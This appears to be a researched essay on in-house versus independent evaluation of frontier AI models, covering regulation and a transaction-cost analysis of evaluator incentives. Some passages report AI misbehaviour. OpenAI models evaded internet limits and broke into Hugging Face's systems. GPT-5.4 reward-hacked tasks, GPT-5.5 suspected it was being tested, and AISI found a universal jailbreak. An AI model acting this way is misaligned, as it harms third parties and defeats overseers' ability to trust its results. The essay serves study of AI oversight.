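# Should frontier AI models be evaluated in house or by independent outside parties?

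## What frontier model evaluation is and who does it now

Frontier model evaluation means testing the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the protections and working practices around them, to learn what risks they pose. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models. They test their own models and also let some nonprofit research groups, specialist firms and government institutes test them. People disagree about how to divide the work. A developer's own staff know the model best and can examine almost anything, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Outsiders have less reason to hope for a good result, but they usually have far less access.

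OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" only for a single test or measurement. It calls the wider judgement, which may also draw on documents and interviews, an "assessment". Most people in the field use "evaluation" for both.

### What gets tested

The best-known tests check for dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model could do, or help someone do, that would cause serious harm. The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists many, including hacking, deceiving people, evading human oversight, automating AI research, and helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page carries the chapter's text.

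The Code lists a model's tendencies, which it calls "propensities", separately from its capabilities. A model may be able to deceive its user but almost never do so. Another may resist changes to its goals or collude with other models without being asked to. Propensities are harder to measure than capabilities. OpenAI's playbook excludes them on the grounds that nobody yet understands well enough how the test setup changes a model's behaviour.

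Evaluators also attack a model's safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and blocks that a developer puts around it to stop misuse. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a single pattern of attack that gets past the safeguards across many requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool that applied the pattern to one request after another. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

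Most recently, evaluators have begun to test developers themselves. AI companies now use their strongest models as agents in their own research, often before the public has access to them, so much of the risk depends on how the company monitors those agents and what it lets them access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Testing the model alone would provide little evidence of whether the restrictions around it worked.

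### One evaluation from checkpoint to report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. METR's measurement of GPT-5.4, described in OpenAI's playbook, shows where the estimate depends on judgement.

An evaluation starts from a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some stage of its development. Outside evaluators usually do not receive this file. Charnock and colleagues report that most outside testing so far has been done through an API, an interface that lets the evaluators' software send inputs to the model and collect its outputs.

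The evaluator then needs tasks, a scoring rule and a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and retry logic that lets a model work through a long job instead of answering one question. METR keeps these nearly fixed so that it can compare models, using one suite of tasks, one scoring method and a few reusable harnesses. When it enlarged the suite and changed its testing software, it announced the change and reran models with the new setup.

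Finding the most a model can do requires elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance with better tools, better prompts and a larger budget. In one of AISI's tests of hacking skill, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. A score taken at 10 million tokens would have been accurate for that budget but would have understated what a patient attacker could achieve. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators who stop while scores are still climbing report their result as a lower bound.

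After the runs end, someone has to read them. The first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers at METR found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the task or scoring to get credit for work it hasn't done. When METR counted only the legitimate successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Other faults can distort a score just as badly: the model may have seen the answers in training, refuse the task, or do badly on purpose (sandbagging), or a missing file may make the task impossible.

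The last step is the report. OpenAI wants it to state the claim being tested, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for these faults. Readers of the GPT-5.4 result need all of that, because the first figure fell by more than half after a judgement about which successes should count, and nobody can repeat that judgement without the transcripts.

### Who does the testing

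In-house evaluation is testing by the developer's employees. OpenAI, for example, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model tries to carry out an attack. Its staff found that GPT-5.5 did better on them when the harness condensed the history of a long session while keeping what mattered, and that testing without this feature would understate what the model can do.

In the second common arrangement, outside evaluators work through an interface, and what they can learn depends on the access it gives them. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, an evaluator can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs). Many levels of access fall between these, such as being able to read the model's reasoning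 traces, its written intermediate thinking. Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator, had access to these traces when it tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model kept answering correctly, scoring 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. A black-box tester would have had only those answers to go on. In the reasoning traces, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. This suspicion makes the good scores weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it did not suspect a test.

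An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's. METR made the first such visit in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents.

The last group is government testers. Of those in OpenAI's account, AISI has the longest list of published work. It has no regulation to enforce, and companies cooperate voluntarily. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 similarly asks but does not require companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

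Who employs the evaluator and how much access the evaluator gets are separate choices, though people often argue about them as if they were one. A company could give an outside firm a model's full weights, or deny its own safety team access to the training logs.

### Information and assurance

An evaluation can give the developer information for its own decisions, such as whether to release a model, what safeguards to add or whether to stop a training run. It can also provide assurance, which is a finding that people outside the company can rely on. Those people include regulators, customers, investors, competitors and anyone an accident might harm.

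OpenAI's discovery that one way of testing on its cyber ranges would give too low a result was useful information for the company, whether or not anyone published it. To be useful for a decision, a result has to be correct, detailed and early enough to act on, but it can be rough and unpublished. Some results should stay secret, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard is itself dangerous.

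Assurance requires a reason to trust the tester or a way to check the work. If OpenAI alone had measured GPT-5.4 and published "about 6 hours", a sceptical reader would have had to ask whether the staff had tried hard enough, whether they had excluded the right runs, and whether the company had other results it had not published. Better testing does not answer those questions, so a developer may have excellent information and be unable to convince anyone of it.

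The reverse also happens, and is probably worse. An independent evaluator with a small budget and a poor test harness can honestly report that it found nothing alarming, which gives the public assurance based on very little information. Whether outsiders should do the testing therefore depends on whether its purpose is information or assurance. A company that hires an outside group because its own staff lack expertise in biology is buying information. If it hires the same group so that a regulator will believe the result, it is buying assurance, and the terms of the contract should differ.

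### What the rules require in December 2026

Very little outside evaluation is compulsory, and the existing rules require outsiders to check different things. Calling all of these checks "audits" tends to obscure the differences.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Enforcement for these providers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Companies still have a strong reason to sign it, because regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act.

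Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model "in addition to" their own staff, with two exceptions. A company may skip the outside test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, roughly meaning that it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and opens no new route to harm. It may also skip the test if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The drafters evidently meant outside testing to inform the developer as well as reassure regulators.

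The Code is also unusually specific about evaluators' working conditions. It says they should have enough time, with 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's activations and written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission.

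American law requires less. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it does not require audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audit requirement does not start until 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

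That audit checks whether the company did what the law and its own published safety framework say. The statute, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and nothing in those words requires the auditor to test a model. For outside testing, the law requires disclosure. Developers must describe their approach to using third parties and, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes, report how far such evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish the audit reports in redacted form, according to Illinois Senate Democrats, so the audits provide assurance to the public as well as the state.

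A federal audit requirement has been proposed but not enacted. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, so the bill might displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit is due. In late August, one representative was still pressing for a committee session on the bill in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the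 House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Developers' promises of outside evaluation in their own safety frameworks leave the decision to the developer. The wording is "as appropriate" in Anthropic's framework and "when available and feasible" in OpenAI's.

The most prominent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks this monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all three. The outsider's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are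 operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This again is mainly a check on the company's controls and monitoring, which an auditor could do well without measuring the full extent of the model's capabilities.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sees it as formalized industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

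The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. A White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits each company to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. These pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the timetable sets a deadline for hiring the auditors but not for completing their work.

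## Transaction cost economics applied to evaluation

Current rules leave developers largely free to decide which tests to run themselves and which to outsource. Transaction cost economics tries to explain how companies make such choices. Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, checking the partner's work and settling disputes. When they exceed the cost of managing its own staff, economists expect a company to do the job itself. This theory is a good guide to what a developer will do when it wants information about its model, but a much poorer guide to who should provide assurance, because the people who need assurance are not parties to the contract.

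### Why companies do some work themselves

Inside a company, a worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager has ordered it. Economists in the 1930s, however, described an economy that prices coordinate with nobody in charge. Ronald Coase wanted to know why companies exist if prices work so well. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) gave the main reason: "there is a cost of using the price mechanism". A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. Employment replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within stated limits.

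Coase thought this mattered more for services than for goods. Someone who buys a service for a long period often can't say at the start what the supplier should do, so the contract sets only the limits and the buyer fills in the details later. Testing a frontier model is this kind of service. A developer signing a one-year contract in January does not know which abilities its September model will have, or which odd result will need another month of work.

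In the United States, transactions inside firms, which managers direct by command, are worth about as much as those in markets, according to *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007), a survey of the evidence on what companies make and what they buy.

Coase did not explain why markets should cost more for some jobs than for others. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) gave an influential answer in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. They looked at what happens after one side has made an investment that is worth much less anywhere else. In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who pays $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would be worth $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere. The remaining $3,000 is the quasi-rent, which the owner would lose if the relationship ended. If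 a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can push the price down only that far, so $2,000 of the quasi-rent is at risk. Using a partner's sunk investment to force worse terms on it is called hold-up.

The press owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper with no other press available loses heavily if it misses a day, so the owner can invent a breakdown and ask for more money. A clear contract doesn't fully prevent this, since the newspaper can't wait for a court to enforce it. Klein and colleagues suggest that a difference in urgency may explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't.

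Companies can protect themselves by contract, by relying on the other side's wish for future business, or by bringing both sides under one owner. Klein and colleagues predict that companies will own highly specialised assets. This prediction depends on their assumption that as quasi-rents grow, the costs of contracting rise faster than the costs of ownership. They also note that the wish for future business gives no protection in the last period of a relationship, when there is none left to lose.

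Oliver Williamson turned these ideas into a general theory. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Tadelis and Williamson, 2012) describes the specificity of the assets involved as the most important feature of a transaction. Assets can be specific because of their physical design, their location, what people have learned, or when somebody needs them. Many suppliers may compete for a first contract, but the winner gains knowledge and builds assets that its rivals lack, so the buyer is no longer choosing among equals for the second contract.

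Specific assets cause problems mainly because the parties can't write a contract covering every eventuality, so uncertainty matters too. When something unexpected happens, independent companies have to renegotiate, and each has an interest in the outcome. In a single company, managers can decide what to do, but incentives are weaker because salaried employees don't keep what they save the company.

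How often a transaction recurs has a less definite effect. Frequent work justifies the expense of a permanent internal team, but it also gives an outside supplier more future business to protect, which makes the supplier more trustworthy.

Williamson assumed that people cannot foresee everything and that some of them will sometimes cheat. Critics say the second assumption encourages managers to expect the worst of everyone. Cuypers, Hennart, Silverman and colleagues (2021), in *Transaction Cost Theory*, reply that the theory only requires that a few people cheat and that nobody can identify them in advance. They also discuss a milder alternative, "bounded reliability", in which people make promises in good faith but break them later because their priorities have changed. This is probably more realistic for a developer that promised its evaluators four weeks but gives them two because a competitor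 has just released a model.

Hybrids fall between the market and the firm. The parties stay independent but bind themselves with long contracts, audits, disclosure duties or private arbitration. Tadelis and Williamson cite a 32-year agreement to supply coal to a power company. They expect hybrids where assets are moderately specific, because the harm from weaker incentives under full ownership would then outweigh the benefit of reducing disputes.

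### How well the predictions have held up

A large literature supports the basic prediction that companies bring work in house when it depends on specific assets. Tadelis and Williamson cite a count of more than 900 empirical papers published between 1980 and 2004 and call the record a success, though Williamson was judging his own theory. Lafontaine and Slade, who are more detached, warn that many studies handle their statistical problems badly, but still find the evidence as a whole often strong enough to overcome much of their scepticism.

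Transaction cost economics does not hold everywhere. Dagdeviren and Robertson applied it to the choice between public and private water and sanitation services and found very little support for the theory, past or present. The exception is relevant because water, like AI safety, matters greatly to people who have no part in negotiating the contract. At least one study, Spraakman's *Transaction cost economics* (1997), has applied the theory to a subject close to this one, in an experiment on internal audit.

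The most famous and most disputed example of hold-up is the ten-year contract General Motors signed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body. The exclusive deal protected Fisher, which had to invest in specialised stamping machines, but in Klein and colleagues' 1978 account, it also left General Motors exposed. The contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, with no charge for capital. Demand then rose steeply, which raised Fisher's output per unit of capital, so General Motors thought it was paying too much. Fisher also refused to build plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors began negotiating to buy the rest of Fisher in 1924 and completed the merger in 1926.

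Klein and colleagues note in their 1978 paper that General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, which is awkward for the hold-up story, but they argue that the Fisher brothers kept control anyway. Coase later rejected the hold-up story, and other economists who went back to the records argued that General Motors wanted closer coordination and the brothers' talents as managers. Klein defended and revised his reading over many years, beginning with *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988).

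The general prediction holds even if the critics are right about Fisher, because companies may merge to coordinate better without anyone having cheated. Tadelis and Williamson blame outside suppliers, who were absorbed in their own problems, for serious delays to Boeing's 787 airliner in 2007, and Boeing eventually bought the company that made the fuselage. Likewise, a developer that doesn't fear being exploited may still keep testing in house so that its testers can change plans on the day the model changes.

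### The specific assets in evaluation

The table applies Tadelis and Williamson's categories to AI evaluation. Its judgements are inferences from the theory, and contracts can change some of them.

| Asset | Who owns it | How specific it is | Who can be held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test software adapted to one developer's internal systems | Usually the evaluator | Very | The evaluator |
| Knowledge of a developer's training pipeline and monitoring | The evaluator's staff carry it, normally under a confidentiality agreement | Very | Both |
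| Security clearance | The individual holds it, with a government's permission | Useful at several developers, but scarce | The developer |
| Secure rooms, accounts and interfaces built for outsiders | The developer | Moderately | The developer |
| A general suite of test tasks | The evaluator | Hardly | Neither, as a rule |

Knowledge of the training pipeline makes the evaluator and the developer dependent on each other. An evaluator's employee who has spent three months learning how the developer filters its data and monitors its agents can't sell that knowledge to a rival developer, and a confidentiality agreement probably forbids trying. The developer can't replace that employee without using another three months of its engineers' time to explain the pipeline to someone new.

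Unlike assets such as adapted software, a security clearance isn't specific to one developer, so an evaluator who holds one can use it elsewhere. But a test involving nuclear or biological secrets may require people with clearance, and so few of them may also understand language models that the developer has no one else to turn to.

The last row shows why an outside market exists. METR can reuse its tasks and harnesses on any company's models, so losing one developer would not make them worthless. An evaluator that invests in such tools is harder for a developer to pressure, but its evaluations are less thorough because general tools miss whatever is peculiar to one company's systems. This fits the prediction by Klein and colleagues that people facing the risk of hold-up invest less in assets that would lock them in.

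Specificity combines with uncertainty. Tadelis and Williamson give a small mathematical model with two probabilities: the chance that the contract will need renegotiating, and the chance that no other supplier could step in when it does. Their numerical example makes buying cheaper as long as the product of the two is below 0.5. That threshold comes from cost figures they chose for convenience, but the multiplication is instructive. Take some invented values for three kinds of test:

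- For a standard set of biology questions, renegotiation might have a chance of 0.2 and an irreplaceable supplier a chance of 0.1. The product is 0.02, so the developer should buy.
- For a hacking test adapted to the developer's own agent software, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.42. This is close enough to the threshold that a hybrid might be best.
- For an attack on the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, and the developer should use its own staff.

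A developer can safely buy very unpredictable work if several evaluators could take it over, and can safely depend on a single evaluator if the work is unlikely to change.

Frequent testing gives large developers another reason to employ their own testers. A company that trains and updates models all year can keep a team busy, but a permanent team may be wasteful for a company that releases one model a year. Secrecy is a further reason to test in house. Cuypers and colleagues describe how later versions of the theory came to include the risk that knowledge will leak to a partner, and an outsider who understands a training pipeline well enough to test it properly has learned things that a competitor would pay for.

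Each way of paying the evaluator has a drawback. Under a fixed fee, the evaluator keeps whatever it does not spend, so it has a reason to economise on elicitation, and half-hearted elicitation is hard to detect from a report. Paying per fault found would be worse, because the number of faults depends on the AI model as well as on the evaluator's effort. In Lafontaine and Slade's model of incentive pay, the best share of output to give a risk-averse worker falls as luck plays a larger part in the output. Reimbursing the evaluator's costs removes the reason to skimp, but Tadelis and Williamson observe that a supplier paid this way tends, within limits, to do what the buyer asks. That suits a developer that wants information, but it is a drawback for outsiders who hope to rely on the report.

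Where information is concerned, the theory favours in-house testing of whatever is new, secret and particular to one company, and outside testing of whatever is standard. The work is divided roughly that way now. OpenAI's own staff run its cyber ranges, while METR uses its general tasks to test models from several developers. METR's visit to Anthropic looks like a mix of the two. These examples fit the theory but are too few to test it.

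### A hold-up in each direction

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator agrees to test a developer's models for a year for $3 million. Before starting, it spends $2.3 million on software that works only with the developer's internal systems. Running the tests will cost another $0.7 million, so the evaluator just breaks even at the agreed fee. If the developer withdrew, the evaluator could adapt the software for other clients and earn $0.5 million from it after costs.

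Once the evaluator has spent the $2.3 million, that sum should no longer affect its decisions. Staying then brings in $2.3 million ($3 million less $0.7 million), while leaving brings in $0.5 million. The $1.8 million difference is the quasi-rent that the developer can threaten.

The developer might use the threat to cut the fee. The evaluator does better to stay than to leave at any fee above $1.2 million, although it will have lost most of what it spent on the software. Or the developer might ask for a softer report instead. It could dispute the word "severe", ask to move a finding to an appendix, or mention that next year's contract is still under discussion. In either case, giving in is worth up to $1.8 million to the evaluator. Softened wording may leave no trace, whereas a fee cut appears in the evaluator's accounts, and no contract can specify in advance how strongly the evaluator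 should word its findings.

A second developer willing to use the same software would reduce the threat. If it offered $2.2 million, with the same running costs, the evaluator could earn $1.5 million by leaving, and only $0.8 million would be at risk. An evaluator's independence therefore depends partly on how many developers would hire it, and there are only a handful at the frontier.

Paying early also helps. If the developer pays $1.8 million at the start and $1.2 million at the end, the evaluator gains $0.5 million whether it finishes the job or leaves, so the developer can no longer threaten it with anything. But the evaluator then has no financial reason to finish, so paying early shifts the risk from the evaluator to the developer.

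The evaluator can have leverage over the developer even if the developer has not paid early. Suppose the developer has promised a government that it will not release a model until a cleared evaluator has reported on it, and only one suitable evaluator has cleared staff. Each week of delay costs the developer $2 million. A replacement would need two weeks to get access and set up, and four weeks to test, the minimum the EU Code suggests. Switching would cost $12 million in delay. Shortly before the launch, the evaluator can demand almost that much on top of its fee, or ask for wider access or the right to publish.

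Like the newspaper without a spare press, the developer now has no backup. It can best protect itself by starting early and keeping a second evaluator ready, even if it rarely uses that evaluator.

Economists count both hold-ups as waste, but they affect the public very differently. An evaluator that a developer can't replace is free to write an unwelcome report, so some of what the developer sees as inefficiency makes the report worth reading. This benefit is limited, because the evaluator may prefer to use its bargaining power to demand a higher fee.

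### Finding a fault and reporting it

Linda DeAngelo brought quasi-rents into the study of company auditors in 1981. Her definition of audit quality, which Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, describe as one of the two most cited, is the probability that an auditor both discovers a fault in the client's accounts and reports it. Written out:

chance that readers learn of a fault = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found

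The formula is useful because a low value for either term makes the product low, yet arguments about in-house and outside testing usually concern only one of them. People who favour in-house testing talk about finding, while people who favour independence talk about reporting.

The figures below are illustrative guesses. Nobody has measured them, and different guesses would change the order. For the last column, suppose the model has a 20% chance of having a serious fault before anyone tests it, testers never raise false alarms, and the reader knows the other figures.

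| Arrangement and audience | Finds | Reports | Product | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, for the public | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 13.0% |
| In-house, for management | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| Outside with black-box access, for the public | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 13.8% |
| Embedded, for the public | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 9.9% |
| Embedded but under pressure, for the public | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 14.0% |

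The in-house team appears twice because its managers learn of 72% of serious faults and the public learns of 40%. A developer can therefore sincerely believe that its own testing is the best available, while a sceptical outsider is right to think that, for the public, it is little better than a weak external test.

Black-box testers report almost everything they find, but they still report slightly fewer faults than the in-house team. They would match the in-house team if they found about 44% of faults instead of 40%. A modest improvement in testers' access could therefore matter as much to the public as a large improvement in the developer's candour.

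The embedded evaluator does best on these numbers, but it falls behind the in-house team if its chance of reporting drops below about 0.57, and at 0.5 it is the worst of the options. A drop in reporting can also mislead readers, which the product alone does not show. If the chance has fallen to 0.5 but readers still assume it is 0.8, they will take a clean report to mean a 9.9% risk when the true figure is 14%.

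A developer can also combine arrangements. Suppose that outsiders with black-box access find only faults that the company's own staff also find, and that each group decides separately whether to report them. The public then learns of 58% of faults, slightly more than with an embedded evaluator alone. Most of the gain comes from faults that both groups find and that the company would not otherwise have reported. This counts in favour of the EU Code's requirement that outside testing supplement the developer's own.

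DeAngelo's formula fits some evaluations badly because it assumes there is a fault to find, whereas a time horizon such as METR's is a quantity. The other common definition Rajgopal and colleagues give, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), treats quality as the amount of assurance a reader gets, which may suit such measurements better.

DeAngelo's other result explains what might lower the reporting figure. An auditor who already knows a client can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it earns a quasi-rent from that client while it keeps the job. The client can take the quasi-rent away by hiring someone else, so the larger it is, the more an honest report may cost the auditor and the less independent the auditor is. The quasi-rent in the example above was $1.8 million.

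Having other clients gives an evaluator a financial reason to be honest, because they may leave if they catch it hiding something. Suppose the evaluator has five clients, each worth $1.8 million to it, and one wants a serious finding removed. If the evaluator refuses, it loses that client and keeps $7.2 million. If it agrees, it keeps all $9 million unless the truth comes out, in which case it loses everything. Refusing is more profitable if the chance of exposure is above 20%. With only one client, refusing is never more profitable, however likely exposure is, because the evaluator has no other income to protect. This calculation covers only money, and plenty of people tell the truth at a cost to themselves, but whether an evaluator with one large client refuses depends entirely on its character.

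DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more trustworthy than small ones. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors reported more cautiously on their larger clients, which is evidence that concern for reputation can outweigh the wish to keep a valuable client. AI evaluators will struggle to copy the large audit firms, because there are too few frontier developers for an evaluator to spread its income across many clients.

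### Where make-or-buy reasoning stops

The theory is about a buyer who can either make something or pay someone else for it. This describes a developer seeking information about its own model, since the developer that pays for a test also uses the result. It doesn't describe assurance, because assurance about a developer has to come from someone else. The developer can produce evidence and publish every transcript, but the assurance then comes from the people who check them. If it instead accepts heavy penalties for false statements, readers are relying on whoever would catch the lie.

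This limits what anyone should conclude from how developers now divide the work. Tadelis and Williamson presume that an existing arrangement is efficient unless somebody can describe a better one and implement it at a net gain. That is a sensible warning against comparing real institutions with imaginary ones. But two companies that choose an arrangement to reduce their own costs have no reason to count the losses of third parties who rely on a bad report. A developer's preference for in-house testing is therefore no evidence that those third parties would prefer it too.

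Coase noticed that rules can move the boundary of the firm. A sales tax applies to goods that companies sell to each other but not to those they make for themselves, so it encourages companies to make more of their own. A legal duty to use outside evaluators has the reverse effect, because it forces a developer to buy evaluations that it might have done more cheaply itself. The justification for such a duty has to be its benefit to other people.

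A developer that owns its evaluation team would struggle to give it the independence of an outside evaluator, even if it promised to leave the team alone. Economists call this the problem of selective intervention. If an owner could let a unit run exactly as an independent company would, and step in only when that did some good, one giant firm could do everything better than many small ones. Tadelis and Williamson argue that this fails because the promise is not self-enforcing, since the owner controls the budget and the accounts and decides what counts as a good reason to step in. The internal teams that the White House Accord requires are in this position. They may find a great deal, but outsiders have only the company's word that nobody pressured them, which is presumably why the accord adds an external auditor and a board committee.

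Williamson came closer to the problem in a 1999 article on public and private bureaucracies, where he argued that some work depends on probity, meaning the loyalty and integrity with which people carry it out. His main example was foreign affairs. A government could hire a company to conduct its diplomacy, but strong financial incentives would be dangerous in a job where disloyalty is hard to see and very damaging. He thought a public agency with secure jobs, weak financial incentives and a culture of service suited such work better, even though it would look inefficient next to a private firm. *Governance as integrity* (2019), a case study of internal oversight at the United Nations, examines probity and independence and criticises Williamson's framework as a way of analysing oversight.

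Evaluation for the public has much in common with Williamson's example. A report that slightly understates a danger looks like an honest one, and the harm may come years later or never. On this reasoning, the public should decide whether to make or buy assurance. It can make assurance by employing testers in a body such as AISI, or buy it from private evaluators whom the public, not the developer, selects and pays. But public bodies depend on developers for access unless a law compels it, and they must recruit people whom developers would pay far more. Tadelis and Williamson insist that anyone comparing public and private arrangements should count the failings of both.

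Changing who pays does not remove the temptation to collude. Jean Tirole's 1986 model has a principal who wants the truth about an agent and a supervisor who looks for it. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence, which it can't forge but can hide by claiming it found nothing. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent will pay for silence. To prevent this, the principal has to make revealing the evidence worth at least as much to the supervisor as hiding it is worth to the agent.

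In evaluation, the principal is the public, the supervisor is the evaluator and the agent is the developer. On the earlier figures, an evaluator that fears losing a contract needs $1.8 million to be no worse off for telling the truth. But if a bad report would delay a launch by six weeks, the evaluator's silence is worth $12 million to the developer. The developer could offer the evaluator $5 million, perhaps as a generous contract for other work, and both would gain. To prevent this, the public would have to pay about $12 million for honest findings or, more practically, make secret deals so risky that the developer would not try one.

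Even that may not be enough, because a supervisor can also agree not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In their model, the principal can safely ignore this kind of collusion in some conditions, particularly when monitoring readily produces information. Frontier evaluation often doesn't produce it readily. In AISI's hacking test, results kept improving up to 100 million tokens, so an evaluator that had secretly agreed to stop at 10 million could have written an entirely true report without suppressing any findings. Whoever commissions a report for the public therefore has to specify how thoroughly the evaluator must look and check that it did, as well as checking what it found.

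## The case for evaluating in house

Developers can get testers to look hard enough for a model's weaknesses simply by employing them. The people who built the model know where those weaknesses are likely to be, and their employer needs the test results before anyone else does.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the fullest statement of this position. It holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes, because internal teams know their own systems and how they developed them. In the typical safety framework it describes, internal teams first test whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it has, they test whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to continue. The companies'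 frameworks make outside testing optional. Google DeepMind promises external evaluations "as appropriate" in its framework, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, and Anthropic and OpenAI make similar promises in theirs.

### What insiders know and can do

In-house evaluators can use training records and past results to investigate behavior that a finished model's test score does not explain. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that elaborate cheating became more common during the run and that training had reinforced it. Staff also checked the company's past results on the hacking test that the agents had been taking, and found that 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made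 up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An outside evaluator with only the finished model might have seen it cheat, but could not have traced the cheating to training or connected it with tasks that may have been impossible.

Insiders also have an advantage in elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside testers by default get models that are public or ready for release. OpenAI gives them more access when it judges that a test needs it, such as a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, even a harmful one. The company's own staff can use such versions at any time, and can retrain the model if prompting isn't enough.

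Companies can also test their models throughout development, while outsiders mostly see a late checkpoint. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in every training run and evaluation where they use tools. An outside test shortly before release can't replace this monitoring, because by then the company has already been using the model internally.

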